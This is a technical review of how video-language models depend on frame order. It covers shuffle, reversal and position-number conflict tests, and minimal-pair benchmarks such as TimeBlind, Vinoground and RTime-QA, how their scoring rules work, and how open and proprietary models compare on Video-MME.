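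Xue and colleagues averaged the scores of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives these averages, along with the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | Temporal divergence | In order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 0.039 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| TemporalBench (short videos) | 0.062 | 68.4% | 67.2% | 66.2% |
| NExT-QA | 0.073 | 81.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
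| PerceptionTest | 0.083 | 68.8% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Video-MME (short videos) | 0.113 | 72.3% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| Vinoground (choose the video) | 0.212 | 56.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| Vinoground (choose the caption) | 0.408 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 38.7% |
| TempCompass | 0.461 | 73.9% | 65.2% | 57.2% |
| TVBench | 0.549 | 54.7% | 42.3% | 33.7% |

The order-gain is 1 to 3 points on the first five benchmarks and 7 to 12 on the rest. A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to how much its score depends on frame order, since TemporalBench is among the least sensitive to it.

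Shuffling a video's frames removes most of the information about their order, while reversing them replaces it with the order of a different event. On Vinoground's caption-choice task, where chance is 50%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls to about chance with shuffled frames and well below chance with reversed ones. The below-chance score suggests that the model followed the order and chose the caption that fits the reversed video.

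TVBench ranks first partly because of how the ranking was made. Xue and colleagues chose three models from a list of eight because they had high scores on TVBench and lost the most when its videos were reversed. They also excluded questions that the models answered better in reverse, which raises the averages. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large for these choices to explain, but the order of benchmarks with similar results means little.

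Benchmarks with low average sensitivity to order still contain some questions that are sensitive to it. Xue and colleagues dropped the NExT-QA questions that all three models got right, and the 200 highest-scoring questions that remained average 1.757, compared with 0.073 for the full set. They combined selections like this into a new set of 1,800 questions and also trained models to be more sensitive to order.

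### Several frames, but not their order

The speed questions in TempCompass, as mentioned earlier, need several frames but hardly their order. The table compares them with the benchmark's other kinds of question. It gives Rahman's figures for both gains in percentage points, averaged over three Molmo2 models and two Qwen3-VL models:

| Kind of question | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order-gain, Molmo2 | Order-gain, Qwen3-VL |
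|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an object | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

Rahman treats overall differences below about 2.5 points as noise from the random shuffles. Accuracy on action questions, which are about what someone or something is doing, hardly depends on having several frames or on their order. The models get about 97% of these questions right with the full video, over 90% in most cases with one frame, and about half with blank frames; chance is 29%.

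For questions about the order of events, the order-gain is larger than the multi-frame gain because the opening frame reveals some of the answers, which raises the single-frame score. To check that the multi-frame gain doesn't depend on that frame, Rahman took TVBench questions that a model got right with the full video but wrong with the opening frame alone, and retested them with other numbers of frames. Molmo2-4B got 18% of them right from one frame in the middle of the video, 41% from two frames, 60% from four and 80% from eight. On the remaining questions, its accuracy stayed around 60% however many frames it received beyond the first.

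A much larger and more recent model, Qwen3.5-122B, shows a similar pattern on a different task. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested it on videos of physically impossible events, most of them made by AI video generators. Replacing the model's 16 frames with a single middle frame lowered its scores on most tasks, but shuffling the 16 frames made little difference. Liu and colleagues count 372 of the 630 clips as requiring a comparison between frames to spot the problem, but many of these comparisons may work in any order. For instance, if a cup is present in some frames and missing from later ones, the difference is still visible after shuffling.

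### Reversing the frames but not their positions

Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have similar gains, and their 8-billion-parameter versions score nearly the same on TempCompass (73.7% and 74.3%). Rahman then tested whether the two models get the order of events from the same source.

In an ordinary reversed video, the last frame comes first in the row of tokens and gets the first position number. Rahman's conflict test also reverses the frames but keeps each frame's original position number, so the last frame comes first in the row but is still numbered last. Yumeng Shi and colleagues introduced this manipulation in 2025, and Rahman added a new way of scoring it.

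Suppose a video's background changes from pink to blue. In the conflict test, the frames run from blue to pink, but their position numbers still place pink before blue. Qwen3-VL answers "from blue to pink", and Molmo2 answers "from pink to blue".

Rahman compared each answer with two labels, one for the forward event and one for the reversed event. Scoring only against the forward label would show that Qwen3-VL's answer to a reversed video was wrong, but not whether the model had followed the reversed frames or made some other error. Using two labels works for questions whose answers flip predictably when the video is reversed. For example, "up and left" becomes "down and right", and "from the kitchen to the garden" becomes "from the garden to the kitchen".

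The table gives results for two such tasks in TVBench. The first two columns of figures cover 232 four-option questions about the direction an object moves. The last two cover 184 two-option questions about scene changes.

| Model, in the conflict test | Direction: reversed event | Direction: forward event | Scene: reversed event | Scene: forward event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61% | 6% | 69% | 31% |
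| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 5% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2-4B | 5% | 62% | 13% | 88% |
| Molmo2-8B | 8% | 67% | 15% | 85% |

The difference between the families is large and holds for both model sizes. Molmo2 can also recognise a reversed event when nothing conflicts. With an ordinary reversed video, the two Molmo2 models chose the reversed event 60% to 65% of the time on direction and 78% on scenes. The conflict test differs from that test only in the position numbers, and changing them flips the answers.

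Much of this result probably follows from how Molmo2 works. In Qwen3-VL, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the sequence itself carries information about order. In Molmo2, image tokens can use information from each other in both directions, so the model gets frame order mostly from the number attached to each frame. Shuffling the frames but keeping their original numbers lowered Molmo2-4B's TempCompass score by only about 1 point, while it lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's by about 10. When Rahman left the frames in order and shuffled only the numbers, Molmo2-4B lost about 18 points and Qwen3-VL-4B about 4.

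Molmo2 relies on position numbers to put the frames in order, but it still has to recognise what each frame shows.

However, the direction in which tokens can draw on each other doesn't fully explain the results. In PerceptionLM, the third family Rahman tested, each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in Qwen3-VL. Yet on questions about changes in an object, the two PerceptionLM models chose the forward event 72% and 71% of the time in the conflict test, and the reversed event 19% and 22% of the time. The three families also differ in their training data and in how they number positions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

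The evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the frames is weaker on TempCompass. On its questions about changes in an object, the 8B version chose the forward event more often than the reversed one (55% to 41%). Rahman attributes this to questions that a single frame can answer, which reversal doesn't affect. On questions that the model had answered correctly from the full video but not from one frame, the 8B version favoured the reversed event by 24 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 45), while the 4B version showed no preference. Selecting questions by a model's own earlier answers can distort the result, so Rahman also tested the 8B version on questions selected by Molmo2's answers, and it favoured the reversed event by 32 points.

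In the opposite conflict, the frames were in order and the position numbers were reversed. As expected, Qwen3-VL stayed at 87% to 90% accuracy on the same kind of question, while the Molmo2 models fell to between 31% and 46%.

### The bias toward forward events

Another possible explanation is that Molmo2 answers according to the usual direction of events, regardless of its input. TempCompass can test this because 95 of its videos are reversed copies of others. Rahman showed the models these reversed copies as ordinary videos, with position numbers that matched the order of the frames.

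Six of the seven models in the study tended to answer questions about reversed videos as if the videos were playing forward. The exception was PerceptionLM-1B, the weakest model, whose errors were no different from random ones. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79% of the questions about the original videos correctly, but only 56% of those about the reversed copies. In 75% of its errors it chose the answer that fits the forward version, compared with about 37% if its errors were random. One clip, a reversed time-lapse of a building's construction, shows the building coming down, but the models answered that it was "being constructed".

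But the bias was about as strong in Qwen3-VL as in Molmo2, so it can't explain why they gave opposite answers in the conflict test. It was also too weak to explain Molmo2's answers. On its own, the bias produced forward answers for about 30% of the reversed clips, while the Molmo2 models gave forward answers to 89% to 97% of the conflict questions about changes in an object.

On TVBench's direction questions, Qwen3-VL-8B unexpectedly did far better on reversed videos (79% correct) than on the originals (38%). In these computer-generated clips, objects often enter quickly and then slow down because of friction. Rahman found that the model's accuracy on the original clips fell from 46% to 9% as more of the motion took place in the first half, which suggests that it judges direction mainly from the late frames. Reversing a clip moves the early motion to the end, where the model can use it. A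 low score on direction may therefore partly reflect which frames the model relies on, and not only whether it understands direction.

### Where the order appears inside the model

Rahman also looked for information about frame order inside the models with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a frame's position in the video from a model's internal vectors. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input in a series of layers, the probe was right 27% of the time at the input to layer 3 and 84% at layer 20, where chance is about 10%. The model therefore seems to compute frame order gradually, in its middle layers.

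With the position numbers reversed, the probe's accuracy never rose above 22%, but the model answered 65.5% of TempCompass questions correctly, compared with 70.3% with normal numbers in the same series of tests. Either the model can answer most questions without the information the probe detects, or it stores that information in a different form when the numbers are reversed. Rahman trained the probe only on normal input, so the probe might miss information stored in a different form.

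The conflict that the test creates never occurs in ordinary use, and the test can't predict how often a model will get the order of events wrong in real videos. All seven models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may rely on different sources. Outside researchers can't run the test on proprietary models, because it requires changing the position numbers inside the model.

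## How can a test make time the only clue?

Removing or shuffling frames shows how much a score depends on time, but only after the benchmark has been built. When Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames for 51 video benchmarks in *Video-Index*, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. Another approach is to write questions that nobody can answer without the order or timing of events. The main tool is the minimal pair, and the simplest kind is a clip and its reversal.

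Suppose the cook from the kitchen clip makes two new clips. In one, the cook lifts the salt and puts it back, then does the same with the pepper. In the other, the pepper comes first. The question for both is "Does the cook lift the salt before the pepper?"

Both clips in a pair contain the same kinds of frames, so an order-blind model gives the same answer for each, as it does for a clip and its reversal. A model that relies on a language prior, meaning what it can guess from the wording of the question, also repeats its answer because the wording is the same, so neither model can get both clips right.

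The events have to be chosen so that a single frame doesn't reveal their order. If the pair were about whether the kettle steamed before the egg cracked, one frame with steam and a whole egg would be enough to answer. Lifting the salt and putting it back leaves the scene unchanged, so a later frame doesn't show that it happened.

### From edited clips to natural ones

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TempCompass*, made their pairs by editing stock footage, in three ways:

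- For direction and for changes in an object, they played a video backwards.
- For speed, they stacked a video and a faster or slower copy of it in one picture, with the faster one on top in one version and at the bottom in the other.
- For the order of events, they joined two videos end to end, then joined them again the other way round.

None of these methods covers questions about actions, which may be why Rahman's models could answer most of them from one frame. In 2024, the best video model got 88.5% of the multiple-choice action questions right but 36% to 46% of the other kinds, where chance is about 30%. Each question is scored separately, so a model gets some credit even if it gives the same answer to both videos of a pair.

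Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) argued in *Vinoground* that reversed and joined clips are easier to tell apart than natural videos, because reversed clips often show impossible events and joined clips contain an abrupt cut. But in Rahman's results on TempCompass, models did worse on reversed clips than on the originals. In either case, a score on such clips may reflect how a model handles strange footage.

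Vinoground uses 500 pairs of natural videos, most of them under ten seconds long. GPT-4 wrote pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as a man eating before watching TV and a man watching TV before eating. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a real video to fit each caption. The two videos in a pair may therefore show different people and rooms, so they match less closely than an edited pair would. This matters little if the differences give no hint about order. Given only one frame, GPT-4o chose the right caption for both videos in 28% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

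The benchmark has three scores. For the text score, the model gets one video and chooses between the two captions, and it must be right for both videos. For the video score, it gets one caption and chooses between the two videos, and it must be right for both captions. The group score requires all four answers to be right.

| Model | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
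| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 59.2% | 51.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 38.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 50.4% | 32.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.2% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 (72B) | 36.2% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o, no frames | 10.0% | 24.6% | 2.0% |

The last row shows the effect of pairing. Without frames, GPT-4o usually chose the same caption both times, so its text score fell well below chance.

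Zhang and colleagues give the chance level for the group score as 16.7%, but that figure is right only for models like CLIP, which give a similarity score to each combination of video and caption. Such a model passes if the two correct combinations get the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to pick two out of four, so random scores pass one time in six. A chatbot answers four separate two-option questions, and blind guessing gets them all right only one time in sixteen, or 6.25%. Most open models scored below 16.7%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's 15.2% is well above chance for a chatbot.

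Newer models do much better on this test. *RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), since revised to include models from 2026, reports a text score of 71.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark from 2025, applied the idea on a larger scale, with 55,000 questions about physical events. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing.

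### Two videos and two questions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, added a second question to each pair, with the opposite answers. In one of their examples, a girl walking in a park speeds up in the first video and slows down in the second:

| Question | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Does the girl gradually speed up? | Yes | No |
| Does the girl gradually slow down? | No | Yes |

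The model sees one video and one question at a time, so each instance takes four trials. A model that always says "yes" gets two of the four right. A model that assumes the girl is speeding up in both videos also gets two right, since it answers both questions correctly for the first video and both wrongly for the second. Instance accuracy counts an instance as correct only if all four answers are right, so both models score zero.

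Li and colleagues also report two scores in between. Video accuracy counts a video only if the model answers both questions about it correctly, and question accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both videos. The model that assumes the girl is speeding up would get 50% on video accuracy and 0% on question accuracy. Every model Li and colleagues tested scored lower on question accuracy than on video accuracy, which suggests that many errors come from making the same assumption about both videos.

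TimeBlind has 600 instances, half with yes-or-no questions and half with two-option questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions and descriptions of the videos, and Li and colleagues then obtained videos to match. Ten people filmed 57.7% of them, keeping the same props, place and camera angle for both videos. Another 24.0% came from the internet, where possible from two parts of the same source video, and simulation software such as Unity produced the remaining 18.3%. Li and colleagues kept an instance only if two reviewers both approved every part.

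GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, which might have given it an advantage. Li and colleagues tested this with 50 additional instances written by people, and GPT-5 scored about the same on those (48.0%, compared with 46.3% on the benchmark).

GPT-5 also took the text-only, single-frame and shuffle tests:

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers | Question accuracy | Video accuracy | Instance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
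| Frames in order | 77.3% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 14.8% | 32.3% | 4.5% |
| No frames | 47.3% | 9.4% | 26.6% | 1.5% |
| Frames shuffled | 49.6% | 10.7% | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.25% |

GPT-5 scores about chance on single answers in all three tests, so neither the wording nor the static content helped it much. Its instance accuracy is below chance because it tends to give the same answer for both videos.

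GPT-5 scored lower on shuffled frames than expected from the test's design alone. Some pairs differ in how long a person holds a cup, or in whether the person shakes it or keeps it still. A person could work out many of these answers from shuffled stills, for example by counting how many show the cup in the person's hand. Shuffling may therefore have confused GPT-5 as well as hiding the order of the frames.

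### Results by level

Li and colleagues sort the instances into three levels: events (what happens), attributes (how it happens) and logic (how several events relate to one another). The logic level includes "temporal topology", which covers all 13 ways two time intervals can be arranged, such as one starting during the other or both ending together.

The table gives instance accuracy for two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Molmo2-8B, and two proprietary ones. The instance counts are calculated from the published percentages.

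| Category | Example of a pair | Instances | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All events** | | 204 | 45.1% | 55.4% | 58.3% | 49.5% |
| Action | Opens or closes a door | 88 | 39.8% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Change of state | Apple turns yellow or red | 116 | 49.1% | 54.3% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| **All attributes** | | 204 | 12.7% | 18.6% | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Speed | Opens a door quickly or slowly | 28 | 3.6% | 10.7% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
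| Force | Opens it gently or forcefully | 18 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Magnitude | Waves slightly or broadly | 24 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 45.8% |
| Direction | Moves left or right | 70 | 20.0% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Duration | Holds a cup briefly or for long | 28 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Repetition | Picks up a cup two or three times | 36 | 13.9% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
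| **All logic** | | 192 | 19.3% | 18.8% | 48.4% | 58.3% |
| Temporal topology | Picks up two things together or in turn | 108 | 21.3% | 20.4% | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| Cause | First or second press turns off a light | 40 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Comparison | Holds the cup or the book longer | 44 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| **Total** | | 600 | 25.8% | 31.2% | 46.3% | 48.2% |

People got 98.2% of all instances right. Li and colleagues find no statistically significant overall difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, although the two have different strengths.

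All four models do worst on attributes. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak grasp of physical properties such as speed and force. That explanation fits the results for GPT-5 and the open models, but not Gemini 3 Pro, whose low score comes mainly from direction and repetition. On the other four kinds of attribute, Gemini gets 49 of 98 instances right, the same rate as on events. Many categories are also small. Force has only 18 instances, of which GPT-5 gets 3 right (16.7%) and Gemini gets 9 (50%).

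These results are for video sampled at 1 frame per second, which can miss a quick repetition. Higher frame rates, larger models and longer reasoning each raised scores somewhat, but scores stayed far below the human level.

### How the scoring rule affects the gap

Gemini 3 Pro gets 76.2% of individual answers right and people get 99.3%, a gap of 23 points. When the same answers are scored by instance, the gap is 50 points, so the scoring rule accounts for more than half of it.

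If a model's errors were spread at random over the four trials, its instance accuracy would be its single-answer accuracy to the fourth power. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is 0.762⁴, or about 34%. The table compares this prediction with the actual result:

| | Single answers | Predicted instances | Actual instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 35.7% | 46.3% |
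| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 55.6% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The better models score above the prediction because their correct answers cluster, so they tend to understand an instance fully or not at all. Keye-VL scores below the prediction, which would happen if it often gave the same answer for both videos.

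Most of the extra 27 points in the gap come from removing credit for lucky guesses. After correcting for guessing alone, Gemini 3 Pro scores 52.4% and people score 98.6%, a gap of 46 points. Requiring all four answers in an instance to be right adds only about 4 points.

The stricter rule is the right one for deciding whether a model can tell two events apart. A model that answers "speeding up" for both videos of the girl hasn't shown that it can, yet half of its single answers are correct. Single-answer accuracy is more useful for estimating how often a model will be right about one video, but only if both events are equally common. In ordinary footage one event is usually much more common, so a model that favors it will score higher there than on this test.

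The strict rule can also fail a model that distinguishes the two videos. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that the girl is speeding up in the first video and 60% in the second. It answers "speeding up" both times and fails the instance. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that strict scoring hides this kind of ability. The paper uses Winoground, the image benchmark on which Vinoground was modelled, where each group has two images and two captions. It counts a group as correct if the right matching of images to captions has a higher total similarity than the wrong one, even if some individual comparisons are wrong. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

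Part of that rise comes from easier guessing, since random scores pass this rule half the time and the strict one a sixth of the time. After correcting for chance, GPT-4.1's score still rises from about 64% to 83%. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, found a similar effect in CLIP-type models. In about 60% of the cases where such a model failed to choose the right image for each caption, it already gave the correct matching a higher total score than the swapped one.

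However, the matching rule assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images, and it uses the scores for both images together. Someone who uploads a single video has no second one to compare it with. TimeBlind's human participants also saw one video and one question at a time, and they got nearly everything right. Instance accuracy is the fairer measure for a claim about what a model can report from one video. A matching score could help explain a failure by showing whether the model failed to detect the difference or detected it but set the threshold in the wrong place.

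### Reversed videos with four options

RTime-QA also uses reversed videos, but leaves out those that look impossible in reverse. Three annotators checked each video that had passed an automatic review, and rejected scenes such as objects defying gravity or streets full of cars driving backwards. The test has 8,420 questions on 639 videos and their reversals, which are about 20 seconds long on average. Most of the questions are about steps in the middle of an event, such as what a person packing a suitcase does immediately after a certain point.

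Each question is asked about a video played forward and in reverse, with the same four options both times. One option is right for the forward video, another is right for the reversed video, and two are wrong for both. Paired accuracy requires the right answer in both directions, so random guessing scores 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%, on average.

The table gives paired accuracy for three open models, all in versions that reason before answering:

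| Model | 32 frames in order | Frames shuffled | First and last frame | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 34.1% | 3.4% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.9% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 7.4% | 18.2% | 1.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B's results without frames show why the reversed videos matter. It answered 51.5% of the questions about forward videos correctly, twice the chance level, by guessing how such events usually go. On a benchmark with only forward videos, it would have received credit for these guesses. On the reversed videos it got 30.4%, and it almost never got both versions right. With shuffled frames, it scored 41.0% on forward videos, worse than with no frames, which is another sign that shuffled input can mislead a model.

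VideoLLaMA3-7B behaves almost like the order-blind model described earlier. For 92.5% of the questions, it gave the same answer whether the video played forward or backward, although the right answers always differ. Its accuracy was 36.0% on forward videos, but its paired accuracy was only 1.5%.

The leading proprietary models clearly use order. Four of them, including Claude Opus 5 (which received the frames as images) and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had paired accuracies between 90.6% and 94.4%. Two of the four were used to make the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol described the events, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed the questions. The two Gemini models were not used for either task and scored just as well.

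The four models score lower on a subset called Core, which has 428 questions that are hard to answer from the first and last frames. They still got 93.5% to 95.3% right on forward videos, but only 60.7% to 67.8% on reversed ones, and their paired accuracy was 55.6% to 64.5%. When the beginning and end of a video don't settle the answer, even these models often describe the event as it would normally happen. Liu, Jin and colleagues selected the Core questions using failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lowers those two models' scores, but the other two show the same pattern.

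The high scores on the full set do not contradict TimeBlind's low ones. RTime-QA tests direction and the order of steps, and has no pairs that differ only in speed or force. The models tested on it are also newer and received 32 frames per video, whereas an average TimeBlind video yields eight or nine at 1 fps.

### What pairs cannot test

TimeBlind's videos last 8.5 seconds on average, so its results are limited evidence of how well models follow events over minutes or hours. Pairs are harder to make with longer videos, because two long recordings are unlikely to differ in only one respect. The two-option questions also name the possible events. A model that can choose between "gently" and "forcefully" might leave force out of its description if it were only asked to describe the video.

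Differences in how people judge force and magnitude can explain only a little of the models' failure. A push that seems gentle to one person may seem firm to another, but reviewers agreed on 93.4% of their judgements about attributes, not much below the 95.6% for events.

Most of the videos are staged, with people acting out a description in front of a fixed camera, so they may be unlike the videos that models have learned from. The internet clips provide a partial check, and scores on them are about the same as on the filmed ones. GPT-5 scored 49.3% on the internet clips and 47.4% on the filmed ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.9% and 48.6%. However, the internet clips are not a random sample, because annotators picked them to fit a description.

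A failed instance also doesn't show why the model failed. The model may not have received the relevant frames, or it may have missed a small movement in them. It may also have seen everything and drawn the wrong conclusion, which is the only one of these causes that is strictly a failure of reasoning.

Some abilities are hard to test with pairs, such as keeping track of an object that disappears behind something and comes back. To test this in *TOC-Bench*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) used software to follow objects through existing videos, recorded when each one appeared, vanished or returned, and turned the records into 45,527 questions. They then removed the 60.7% of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text alone, from a single frame or from shuffled frames. From the rest, they sampled 3,000, of which 2,323 passed human review.

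People scored 89.3% on these and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 47.1%, while random guessing would score 30.4%. GPT-5.5 was particularly poor at counting repeated events, getting 18.3% correct compared with 84.0% for people.

Filtering works with ordinary videos, but it gives a weaker guarantee than pairing because the questions that survive depend on the model used as the filter. Qwen3-VL-8B, the filter model, scores 25.2% on the finished test, below chance, presumably because the filter kept questions that this model tends to get wrong.

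A filter can also miss a shortcut that a pair would block. One category is about whether a returning object is the same one as before, and judging by the percentages, it has only 23 questions. Several weak models score 100% on it, one scores 0%, and a model that receives a single frame scores 87%. Most likely, nearly all the right answers are the same, so a model's score depends on which answer it tends to give.

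## How do open video models compare with proprietary systems?

Proprietary models score higher on minimal-pair tests. On TimeBlind, GPT-5 got 46% of instances right and Gemini 3 Pro got 48%, while the open-weight Molmo2-8B got 31%. Score tables from the makers of open models often show a smaller gap or none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how testers ran the models, which go back at least to 2024.

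### Two open models from 2024

VideoLLaMA 2, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, encodes each frame separately, so any comparison between frames has to happen later. Cheng and colleagues moved part of that work into the connector between the encoder and the language model. Their spatial-temporal convolution (STC) connector works as follows when the model receives eight frames:

1. The image encoder divides each frame into 24 × 24 = 576 squares and computes a vector for each, which gives 4,608 vectors.
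2. A first block of layers combines information from neighbouring squares of the same frame.
3. A three-dimensional convolution merges every eight vectors into one. The eight come from a patch of two by two squares in two consecutive frames. This leaves 576 vectors.
4. A second block refines the result, and final layers convert it into tokens for the language model.

Only the third step concerns time. A convolution multiplies the earlier and later frames by different learned weights, so it can detect that a fork moved left between them. Pooling, a simpler method, summarises the vectors by a fixed rule such as averaging, and the average of two frames is the same in either order. Cheng and colleagues also wanted to keep the tokens in their original sequence, because a language model relies on a consistent order.

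They compared several connectors on three benchmarks, with these results (percentage of correct answers):

| Connector | Tokens | MVBench | EgoSchema | ActivityNet-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling within each frame | 1,152 | 46.9 | 36.5 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| Pooling across two frames | 576 | 44.5 | 41.1 | 48.1 | 44.6 |
| STC connector | 576 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 47.6 | 45.1 |

The STC connector has the best average score and uses half as many tokens as the first design, but it outperforms that design only on EgoSchema. Pooling across two frames, which ignores their order, achieves most of that gain. EgoSchema is also a poor test of order, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on it with shuffled frames. This comparison is therefore little evidence that the connector improved temporal reasoning.

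Qwen2-VL, released the same year by another Alibaba team, represents time through its position numbers. An ordinary language model numbers tokens in a single sequence. If a frame takes 300 tokens, the same spot in the next frame is 300 places further on, and that distance changes with the size of the picture. Qwen2-VL uses separate numbers for time, height and width, so a corner of the blue bowl might be (4, 9, 6) in one frame and (5, 9, 6) in the next, which marks it as the same place one step later. The moving fork's height or width number would change too. Separate numbering also keeps the numbers small, because a thousand frames need time numbers only up to 1,000, while a single sequence would reach 300,000.

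This gives the model a way to represent movement but does not ensure that it learns to use it. As described earlier, Qwen2-VL-7B could not distinguish forward clips from reversed ones.

In 2024, researchers usually compared such models with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows two of the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used. One is Video-MME, whose videos last from 11 seconds to an hour:

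| Model | Frames | EgoSchema | Video-MME, frames only | Video-MME, with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 (7B) | 16 | 51.7% | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 (72B) | 16 | 63.9% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 72.2% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 63.2% | 75.0% | 81.3% |

These scores come from three groups. Cheng and colleagues tested their own model. The companies reported the EgoSchema scores for their proprietary models. The Video-MME scores for those models come from the benchmark's creators, and *Video-MME* reports the same 75% and 71.9%. The larger VideoLLaMA 2 appears to match Gemini 1.5 Pro on EgoSchema but trails it by 14 points on Video-MME. Some of that gap may arise because VideoLLaMA 2 was given only 16 frames per video, or about one every four minutes of an hour-long video.

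Feng and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on Video-MME. It came closer, scoring within 4 points of the score the benchmark's makers reported for GPT-4o, but few of its points came from questions classified as temporal.

### How Video-MME filled up

Later Qwen models accepted far more frames and, as described earlier, represented time in different ways. According to Qwen's release page, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, was trained on text and images together from an early stage and is better than Qwen3-VL at visual understanding.

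Developers' own results suggested that open models had caught up with proprietary ones. The Decoder's *Qwen3-VL can scan two-hour videos and pinpoint nearly every detail* reports that the largest Qwen3-VL often beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in benchmark results published by Alibaba, although many of those tests used still images. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reports that it came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro on VideoMMMU, which tests learning from educational videos.

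On Video-MME, most of the leading scores are now within a few points of one another. The table combines Qwen's own result, from a copy of its release notes in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), with entries from two sites that collect published scores, Codesota's *Video-MME* and Wizwand's *Video Question Answering on VideoMME w/ sub*:

| Model | Kind | Video-MME | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
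| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 90.4% | August 2026 | Tabbit |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 87.8% | February 2026 | Wizwand |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 87.7% | April 2026 | Codesota |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 87.5% | February 2026 | Wizwand |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 87.5% | February 2026 | Codesota |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 87.4% | February 2026 | Codesota |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 86.9% | February 2026 | Wizwand |
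| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 80.5% | February 2026 | Wizwand |

The Tabbit and Wizwand figures are for tests with subtitles, while Codesota does not specify whether its tests included them. Gemini 3 Pro scores no higher than its predecessor, and Qwen3.5-397B scores the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The two were no longer tied on a harder test that included some of the same models.

### Video-MME-v2 and its groups of questions

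In April 2026, Fu, Yuan and colleagues released *Video-MME-v2*, a harder test than their earlier Video-MME. It has 800 YouTube videos, averaging 10.4 minutes, with four questions each. Nearly all of the 3,200 questions have eight options, so chance is about 12.5%. At least one wrong option per question fits part of what the video shows but contradicts a detail. Twelve annotators and fifty reviewers spent 3,300 hours on the test and removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone.

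The questions fall into three levels:

- **Level 1** covers information that does not depend on order, such as the colour of a cloak, a number on a screen, or what is visible when a certain sound is heard.
- **Level 2** covers actions, order, change and cause. Annotators had to write questions on repeated actions, for example, that shuffled frames would make unanswerable.
- **Level 3** adds plot, social behaviour, physical reasoning and knowledge taught in the video.

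Fu and colleagues do not report a shuffle test, so how strictly Level 2 depends on order remains unconfirmed.

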